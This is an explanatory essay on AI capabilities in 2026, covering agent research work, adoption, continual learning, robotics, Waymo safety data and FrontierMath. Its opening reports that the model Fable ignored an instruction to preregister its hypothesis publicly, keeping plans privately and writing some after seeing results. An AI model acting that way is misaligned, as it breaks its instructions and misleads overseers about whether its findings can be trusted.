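The research paper needed the most correction. Fable chose its own question, found public data and studied what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records did not show a matching change in business activity, so the extra companies probably did little business. On first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student.

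Mollick had told Fable to register its hypothesis and methods publicly before the analysis, but it kept the plans in its own files and wrote some of them after seeing results. A researcher who already knows the results can choose the hypothesis to fit them. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never removed anything. A different model, GPT-6 Pro, acted as a reviewer and twice found problems that Fable had to fix. Mollick had spent less than an hour on the paper, but nobody had checked it completely. A full check could take days, and without one nobody knows whether the paper is sound.

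Fable did the production work in all of these jobs very quickly, but Mollick had to judge whether the results were any good. The agents on OSWorld 2.0 also lacked that judgment when they handed in work without checking it.

An AI agent that ran a real shop in San Francisco reportedly lost about $62,000. On its own, this is weak evidence about the agent's ability, because many new shops lose money under human managers, and any manager has to pay rent and wages. A useful comparison would need a person with the same premises, budget and time. But the loss does count against any claim that an agent can already be trusted to run a profitable business alone.

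### What slow adoption can show

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased releases of finished software. Firms may therefore not get much more done even if models can match professionals at many tasks.

This can happen even if the model's code is excellent. Suppose a team needs 100 days for a release and spends 40 of them writing code. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, those 40 days shrink to about 13, and the release takes about 73 days. The team releases only 36% more often because planning, reviewing and testing take as long as before. The finding would also make sense if much of the new code were poor and people had to spend extra time repairing it. Figures for activity and releases aren't enough to distinguish these two cases. It would help to measure how much time reviewers spend on each change and how much of the code they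 throw away.

The speed of adoption is also ambiguous evidence of a model's ability. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval partly because adoption lags behind ability. A hospital may avoid a capable model because of privacy law, old software or an existing contract. A firm can also adopt a model quickly for reasons that have little to do with human-level ability, as offices did with spreadsheets.

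Adoption is better evidence of what the models can do where these obstacles are small. OpenAI's researchers get new models first, know how to use them and have good reason to give them work. Yet the company estimates that its agents still finish fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Privacy law and old contracts can't explain much of that shortfall.

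## Learning after deployment

Microsoft and Google set a model's weights before they sell it, and nothing a customer types afterwards changes them. If you correct a new employee's invoice in March, you expect the April one to be right, but a model will repeat the mistake unless its input includes the correction again.

In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency among the abilities that AI still lacks, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, which reflects the same gap in continual learning.

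### Three places to keep a correction

Suppose an agent prepares invoices for an exporter, and a clerk tells it to put the customs number for Norwegian orders in the reference field. The correction goes into the context window, and the model follows it for the rest of the conversation, as GPT-3 followed the examples in its prompt. The correction is lost when the conversation ends, or sooner if the harness summarises a long record and leaves it out.

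Keeping everything in context is expensive because the model processes it again at every step. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million input tokens, a 200,000-token record costs $1.60 each time, before any discount for repeated text, while a 2,000-token page of notes costs 1.6 cents.

The harness can instead write the correction down. Many products store notes in a database, convert each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the notes whose numbers are closest to those of a new request. Others use a skill, which is a text file of instructions for one kind of job. With an example skill in Microsoft's documentation, an agent checks travel requests against a list of restricted countries, a budget and blackout dates. The agent first reads only the skill's name and description, and loads the rest when a request matches. The clerk's correction would be one more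 line in such a file. Anyone can read or delete that line, but it helps only if the agent finds it. A search for an order to Tromsø may miss a note about Norway.

The last option is further training, usually called fine-tuning, which changes the weights. One sentence is too little to train on, so a developer might prepare a few hundred correct invoices. The model can then follow the rule without reading a note, and it may also learn patterns that are hard to put into words. But nobody can simply delete the rule from the weights when the customs form changes. The exporter would also have to repeat the fine-tuning for next month's model, whereas it could reuse its notes.

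| Place | What it keeps | What it can lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | the exact words and everything around them | all of it, when the conversation ends | rereading at every step |
| Notes, skills or a database | whatever a person or program wrote down | details left out, and notes the search misses | upkeep and removal of outdated notes |
| New weights | rules and habits, with no text to read | older skills, and all of it when the model is replaced | examples, training and new tests |

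*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers all of these in one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is everything the harness keeps, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. In ordinary use of a commercial model, only s changes.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Companies could in principle train their models on each day's corrections. One reason they don't is catastrophic forgetting, which *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on new data.

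A network can lose old knowledge when it learns something new because different pieces of knowledge share the same weights. For example, a tiny network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, correctly gives 4 for the input (1, 1). Suppose a developer then trains it to give 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 6. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 would get both right, and training would find them if the developer mixed the old example in with the new one.

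In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the effect in an experiment. They trained a network on 17 sums that involved adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on sums that involved adding two. After about 15 rounds of the new training it could answer almost none of the original sums, whereas a child who learns to add two still remembers how to add one.

Language models usually forget less than that. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists several earlier experiments. In one, by Luo and colleagues, repeated fine-tuning lowered scores on the MMLU exam questions by about 10%, and larger models forgot more. In another, which used a different sequence of training, scores fell by about 2%. A third suggested that fine-tuning makes a model infer the wrong task, so an ability may remain in the weights even when the model no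 longer shows it.

### Remedies inside the network

The simplest way to stop a network forgetting old tasks is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. It works, but a customer who fine-tunes a commercial model doesn't have the original data. Other methods penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, adjust the direction of each update, or add new weights for new tasks.

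*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the network's final layer, which has a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. When a developer trains a model on Korean text, most English tokens rarely appear, and each step pushes their weights slightly in the wrong direction. These pushes would be tiny if they were proportional to the slope of the error, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each slope by its typical size plus a small constant, ε. When ε is much smaller than the slopes, a token with a slope of 0.0001 moves about as far as one with a slope of 0.1. Raising ε to 0.01 reduces the first token's movement to about 1% of a full step and the second's to about 91%.

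Raising ε for that layer alone removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in all seven stable experiments, on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For example, a 0.50 increase in the error on old text after further training would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.30. Adding replay removed 79.8% of the forgetting in the Korean experiment. Repairing the weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

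Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, report an even better result from undoing the fine-tuning changes that are large relative to the original weights. They say this limits forgetting to 0.25% while keeping 99.67% accuracy on the new tasks. Growing a large model out of a smaller one helped only modestly in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), where reasoning and reading comprehension still got worse over a series of training rounds. A deployed model that learned every day would go through hundreds of rounds, so even a small loss in each could add up.

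Around the end of 2024, Google researchers Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni presented a new network design called Titans. A Titans model contains a small extra network that serves as memory, and its weights keep changing while the model reads. The size of each change depends on how surprising the text is, measured by the slope of the memory's error. A forgetting term shrinks old contents to make room. They reported that Titans could handle more than two million tokens of context and beat GPT-4 on a test of reasoning over very long documents. However, the memory starts afresh with each new text, so the design is better suited to reading long records than to learning over months.

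*Nested Learning* (2025), by an overlapping team at Google, treats a model and its training as learning processes nested inside one another. In Hope, the test model, some parts update quickly and others slowly, so new information doesn't have to overwrite old knowledge at once. At up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did slightly better than Titans and clearly better than an ordinary transformer on standard language tests. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has shown that one can work for months, learn a job and keep its old skills.

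### What customers could buy in late 2026

Microsoft released a preview of long-term memory for Foundry agents in late 2025. The memory stores chat summaries, user preferences and other context across sessions, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Agent Service Simplifies State Management with Long-Term Memory Preview* (2025). In June 2026, Microsoft added procedural memory, which records how to carry out a task so that an agent can reuse a method that worked before (Microsoft, 2026). Customers can read, change or delete individual records and set an expiry date.

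Foundry can also help developers use an agent's mistakes to improve it. Its Insights tool finds recurring failures in the records of the agent's work. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) explains that Agent Optimizer, parts of which were still in preview in November, then proposes and ranks changes to the agent's instructions, skills or choice of model. According to Brady, the optimizer never automatically changes an agent already in service.

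Microsoft's example is Gulf Air, which put two agents into service on 9 November to answer managers' questions about the airline's operations. Its team generated about 10,000 possible test questions and ran selected ones, usually 100 at a time. After each batch, people studied the failures, changed the instructions, tools or code, and tested again. Colleagues who hadn't designed the tests found problems that the tests had missed. Microsoft's account shows how much human work went into improving the agents, but it gives no before-and-after scores to show how much they improved.

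Microsoft's researchers warn that when an agent rewrites its own skill files, they tend to get longer and drift with each rewrite, and a revision that looks sensible can make the agent worse. Their remedy, SkillOpt, limits the size of each edit and accepts it only if the agent does better on a set of check tasks. The Geek's *Microsoft представила SkillOpt и AI Engineer Coach для вайбкодинга* reports Microsoft's claim that SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's scores by an average of 23.5 percentage points without changing its weights. The baseline was the model without any instructions, which is easy to beat.

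Customers who want to change the weights can use Frontier Tuning, which Microsoft introduced in June for its MAI models. It applies reinforcement learning to a company's workflows and the records its agents produce. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that a model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 and ran up to ten times more efficiently. Since 2025, Google Cloud has sold a Memory Bank that saves facts from an agent's conversations and a service that fine-tunes some Gemini models on a customer's examples.

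All of this is useful but still some way from continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes five tiers of ability. At the lowest, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when it updates. At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within one kind of task, and at the third it can also do so in unfamiliar fields. According to the paper, current agents show only early signs of the second tier. Foundry's improvement loop doesn't reach that tier because developers choose which failures to fix and approve every change.

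### Tests over many sessions

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't prove that a system learned anything along the way, since it might have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every problem:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

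A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 available points, or 25%.

The test covers six kinds of work, including software, sales forecasts and poker. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database that has misleading labels and stores prices in different units. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

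| Method | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, an agent that summarises long records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, a searched store of notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Everything kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
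| Notepad that the model edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Everything kept in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built for memory. Plain context did get the top score, but searched notes did as well as full context with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini. Both differences are well within the margins of error. More worryingly, the systems often kept relying on early wrong conclusions even after feedback had shown them to be wrong. Notes can make this worse, because the system reads a wrong note again each time.

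*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on longer assignments. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five jobs for the same role, and later jobs build on earlier ones. In one task, an agent reviews upgrades to a computer chip's design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. To pass a job, the agent must meet every requirement on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. If it fails, it can't go on to the next job, and the remaining jobs in the task also count as failures.

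The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the jobs when it could revise a failed submission once, and completed all five jobs in 28 of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7% in one harness and 24.0% in another, so the software that keeps the notes made a large difference even though the model's weights were the same.

These scores are weaker evidence of learning than the exam's name suggests. Opus 5 passed the second job in 66% of the tasks in which it had passed the first. Among the tasks still running at each stage, its pass rates for the next three jobs were 69%, 85% and 70%. Experience may have helped it with harder work, or the tasks it was bad at may have already dropped out. The exam doesn't compare these results with those of agents that start each task afresh, which its organisers say would be needed to isolate the effect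 of knowledge carried over between tasks.

Neither set of results includes human scores. A new employee might gain far more than 25% on the database questions, but nobody has published that measurement. The results also exclude systems that update their weights, although *Continual Learning Bench* would allow them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes several other tests from 2025 and 2026, and adds one in which agents carry experience from one machine-learning project to the next.

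### Whether context and notes are enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case that language models don't learn on the job as people do in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent many hours trying to get the models to help with his transcripts and articles. Their first attempts were often decent, but he couldn't teach them to improve over time, as he could a human editor. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first attempt.

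METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who knew its software, which gives an idea of how much such experience helps. An agent that started every day without that experience would keep being slowed by the lack of it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed in a 2026 interview with Patel, arguing that broad training and what a model can learn within a long context may be enough for most of the economic value. A person would need several days to read a million tokens, which a model can take in within minutes. Unlike a person, an agent can also read a company's entire manual on its first morning and make a note available to all its copies as soon as it writes it.

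Amodei's argument is strongest for facts and rules, such as the customs number. The saxophone example is about skill and taste, which are hard to write down, and Patel is probably right that notes are a poor way to pass them on. The gains of 25% or less in *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that models from the first half of 2026 were not yet using even their written experience well. Better models may use notes more effectively even if the way weights are updated doesn't change.

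### A child's words and a model's tokens

People also seem to learn from much less material. Children hear very roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so under 100 million by age 13. Meta's small Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. On the contest's language tests, the best entries in the first round beat some models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden words. It chose the grammatical sentence from a pair well over 80% of the time, but on a test of basic knowledge about the world it scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A childhood's worth of words therefore seems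 enough for a network to learn much of grammar, but not enough to learn what a child knows about the world.

In 2023 and 2024 the contest limited the amount of training text but not how many times entrants could train on it, and those who used more computation tended to score higher. Since 2025 the rules have also limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

One objection to the comparison is that it leaves out the other senses. Yann LeCun has estimated that about two million nerve fibres carry visual information to the brain, at roughly one byte per second each. Over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, this comes to about 115 terabytes, nearly twice the 60 terabytes of text in 15 trillion tokens. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and blind children still learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words. In the 2024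 BabyLM round, no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, which shows that current methods gain little from adding vision.

A stronger objection to comparing networks with children is that a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts from random weights. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called a model's initial training a "crappy evolution" for this reason. On this view, a child should be compared with a trained model that learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and models look much more efficient in that comparison. Yet the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, less than a gigabyte, and most of it has nothing to do with language. It can't contain a vocabulary or a store of facts, though it could contain a better way of learning, which current networks may lack.

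For many products the difference matters little, because a developer trains a model on the 15 trillion tokens once and millions of customers use it. It matters more for work with few written records. A small manufacturer may have only a dozen examples of a rare machine fault. An apprentice can learn from them, but a model that needs thousands can't unless its earlier training covered something similar.

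## Robots and driverless cars

A shortage of training examples is a bigger problem in robotics than in almost any other field. The web holds trillions of words, but hardly any records of the motor commands that make a hand tie a knot. Google tries to get round this with Gemini Robotics by starting with a model that has learned from text and pictures what a watering can looks like, then training it to move a robot.

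### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. RT-2, a Google model from 2023, represented these movements as ordinary tokens. It divided the range of each kind of movement into 256 numbered steps. If a gripper can move between 5 cm left and 5 cm right, step 192 means about 2.5 cm to the right. Other numbers set the height, the angle and how far the gripper opens. The robot moves, the cameras take a new picture and the model predicts the next set of numbers.

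The model learns mainly from demonstrations, in which people operate robots by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training makes the model more likely to produce the recorded movements. But a robot that drifts slightly off course may see a scene that no demonstration covered, and its next movement may take it further off course.

The first version of *Gemini Robotics* (2025) combined Gemini 2.0 with robot-specific training. A large network in the cloud interpreted the scene, and a small one on the robot produced the movements. The whole process took about a quarter of a second. A robot that follows 50 commands a second needs 12 or 13 in that time, so the model sent commands in batches. Longer batches make the motion smoother, but the robot reacts later if an object slips.

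Google had already tried to make up for scarce data by sharing it between robots. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled over a million recorded robot runs from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions. A model trained on the pooled data did about 50% better on average than the methods that laboratories with little data had built for their own robots. Skills could therefore partly carry over from one robot to another.

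The current line also divides the work between two large models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that monitors the room, breaks a request into steps and checks progress, while the vision-language-action model controls the body. Together they can handle tasks lasting several minutes. A smaller version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed machine with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That is far less data than training a model from scratch requires, but a person can pick up an unfamiliar tool and use it at once.

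### The success rates of Gemini Robotics

Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, had mixed results even on simple jobs. It picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%, according to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates of 74.2% to 89.6% on tasks with two-fingered grippers, and 32% to 92% with five-fingered hands.

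Google announced version 2.5 on 10 November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Google tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a robot that doubles its success rate from 32% to 64% still fails more than one attempt in three. A task that already had a 92% success rate can't improve by even 9%, so the published range can't apply to all the older tasks.

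The best result comes from two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and placed them on trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. Infobae doesn't give the number of attempts, so the precision of that figure is unknown. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 90% to 98% with 100 attempts and about 95% to 97% with 1,000.

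The factory was a real workplace, but the model had already practised the job. Apptronik's chief executive credited the improvement to a few weeks of extra training, and said that little performance was lost in the move to the factory. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told reporters that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and a broad range of abilities, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. A 96% success rate on one practised job is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a kitchen it had never seen.

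The robot's 96% success rate is also lower than factories need. RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи опановують людську моторику* says that people make almost no mistakes at such repetitive work, though it cites no measurement. A worker who got 99.9% of the parts right would make one mistake in 1,000, while the robot would make 40. Speed is harder to compare because Google reports gains relative to its own earlier robots. In July, Parada wrote that the robots still needed to move faster.

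Most customers can't test any of this. Developers can use the planning model through Google AI Studio, but Google provides version 2.5 only to robotics partners such as Apptronik, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics. It has not announced a price or a date for general access.

### A robot arm in a room it had never seen

The best independent evidence of how a robot model performs in an unfamiliar room is about a competitor to Microsoft and Google. In 2025 Jie Wang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, a test of a freely available model from the start-up Physical Intelligence. They used the same type of robot arm as in the model's training data, but in their own laboratory and with their own objects.

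Over more than 300 trials, the robot got an average of 42.3% of the way through its tasks. As on OSWorld 2.0, this score gives credit for partly finished tasks. The model coped with transparent objects and with people moving in the background, which many older systems could not have done. But it sometimes froze mid-task, partly because it chose each movement from the current images and had no memory of what it had just done. It also misjudged distances when closing the gripper.

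Wang's team did not time people on the same jobs, but an adult would finish nearly all of them at the first attempt, since they were things like picking up an object and putting it in a container. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones are probably better. A fair test of Gemini Robotics would still look much like this one, with new rooms, new objects, no extra training and outside testers who publish every trial.

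### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) compares the first 56.7 million of these miles, up to January 2025, with human driving. The study is peer-reviewed, but Waymo's own staff wrote it. They built the human benchmark from crash records for the same areas and for similar vehicles and roads. They counted three kinds of crash, regardless of fault: those with any reported injury, those in which an airbag went off, and those with a suspected serious injury or a death.

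Waymo's rate was lower in all three categories. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76–98%). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists other results from the study, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists.

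Serious crashes are rare, so their numbers are less certain. A later edition of Waymo's own figures gives 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 35 fewer, which implies three actual crashes against about 38 expected. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 77% to 98% for the reduction.

Waymo has published rates of 0.74 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.97 for the human benchmark. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year on the streets where Waymo operates would be in an injury crash about once every 21 years at the human rate and once every 113 years at Waymo's.

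An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still clear advantage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that 64 of Waymo's crashes in about 50 million driverless miles were serious enough for a police report, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing for random variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but TechSpot attributes this to the small number of miles driven there.

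The benchmark is the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. EVwire adds that the comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and that Waymo has to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but the result still holds, because a reduction of two thirds or more leaves a lot of room for error and the outside study supports the same conclusion.

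### Where the cars drive, and who helps them

Waymo's cars drive only in selected areas. Before starting service in an area, the company makes a detailed map of its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The cars then compare the map with what their cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) pick up. A person with a driving licence can drive in an unfamiliar town without such a map. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, but it suspends service in some storms.

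When a driverless car's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a request to a remote employee. The employee looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, but the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about every 43 cars, too few for people to be doing the driving. The assistants still matter, though. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many sent a request for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road.

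Some failures are also strange by human standards. Waymo's cars crash far less often than the average driver, but they have repeatedly broken a basic traffic rule. The Austin school district reported about 20 cases in late 2025 in which they illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem.

Driving a car also involves controlling far fewer movements than using a hand. The software sets the steering, the accelerator and the brakes, whereas one of Apollo 2's hands can move in 22 separate ways. The hand also has to touch things with the right force, while a car has to avoid touching them. If driving software can't interpret a situation, it can usually stop the car, but a robot that stops halfway through pouring a drink has failed at its task. Waymo also had years to collect data on one job in a handful of cities. Its system could rank very high for performance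 on the Levels of AGI grid and still be classed as narrow.

Sister companies can produce better-than-human driving and a robot that drops things in the same year, and it would be a mistake to treat either result as typical. Waymo's driving is no less safe because robots do poorly at picking things up off the floor, but its record is not evidence that a household robot is close.

### LeCun's case for a world model

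Yann LeCun, who trained the postcode reader of 1989, attributes this unevenness to a lack of knowledge about how the physical world works. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive with some 20 hours of practice because the teenager already knows how objects move and what happens to a car that leaves the road. He thinks language models can't get enough of this knowledge from text, so they are not a path to human-level intelligence. He also argues that they produce one token after another without first working out the consequences, so small errors add up.

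His alternative, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if a machine takes a given action. Predicting every pixel of the future would be wasteful, since nobody needs to know how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design, called JEPA, first turns the scene into a shorter list of numbers and makes its predictions there:

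ŝ = P(E(x), a)

Here x is the current scene, E is the network that summarises it, a is an action, and P predicts ŝ, the summary of the next scene. Training reduces the gap between ŝ and the summary of the actual next scene. E could learn to give every scene the same summary, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so the training method has to prevent this. To plan, the machine uses the model to test many actions and picks the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the goal.

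Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, tested the idea on robots in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The network learned from over a million hours of video, and then from less than 62 hours of recorded robot movements. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Given pictures of the goal, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. This is impressive for so little robot data, but there were few trials, each movement took about 16 seconds to plan, and the tasks were much simpler than tying a bow. On IntPhys 2, a Meta test of telling whether a video breaks the laws of physics, people scored close to perfect, while V-JEPA 2 and the other models scored close to what guessing would get.

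LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that works on world models. So far, there is more evidence for his criticism of language models than for the replacement he proposes.

Learning to predict text or moves may produce a model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers, it predicted moves that suited the altered board. The network had therefore learned more than which moves tend to follow each other. But an Othello board, with 64 squares and exact rules, is much simpler than a kitchen.

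Google's Gemini Robotics is built on a general model that learned from text and images, and that training evidently helps it to recognise objects and follow instructions. LeCun could fairly object that Google had to add large amounts of robot data, and that the robots' hands are still their weak part. Still, developers can add physical experience to a language model, as Google did, so they don't have to choose between the two.

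Others reply that none of this matters for human-level intelligence, which they would judge on mental tasks alone, as Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues do in their definitions. They are right that physical ability isn't required, since a person paralysed from the neck down has lost no intelligence and it would be odd to demand more of a machine. But this doesn't fully answer LeCun, whose argument is about prediction. A paralysed person can still see that a glass is about to fall off a table. Researchers could test a model for the same ability using video, and a failure would count against it even under a purely mental definition.

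## Original research in mathematics and AI

Mathematical research requires no physical work, and a computer can check a finished proof. Language models should therefore do much better in mathematics than in robotics, and in 2026 they began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But researchers also have to choose worthwhile questions and judge the value of the answers, and there is much less evidence that models can do either.

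### FrontierMath Tier 4: hard questions with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

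A model can run short programs before it submits its one final answer. It doesn't have to prove the answer, so a correct guess scores as much as a complete argument.

The vetting missed many errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and in June Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the old answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on that tier.

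When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, Google's AI co-mathematician reached 48%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The corrections explain little of the rise since the launch, because 5% of the original 50 problems is only about 8% of the 31 sound ones.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, with their solutions. The results don't suggest that this gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI. Astra missed only about one problem in the whole set, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too.

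Few mathematicians could work on number theory, analysis and algebraic geometry at this level, so Astra probably has a wider range than any one person. But somebody already knew the answer to each of these questions.

### 68 conjectures that were still open

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website, and in August 2026 he chose 68 conjectures for a new Epoch test. No one had proved or disproved any of them, and he judged that a human solution to any one would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

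In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom required models to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean file states a theorem and gives every step of the argument, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

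A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but that solution cost $405, and the researchers counted only those that cost less than $300. Astra's attempts had accidentally received almost twice the intended budget because OpenAI had not yet published its prices.

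With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. Astra made another 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them.

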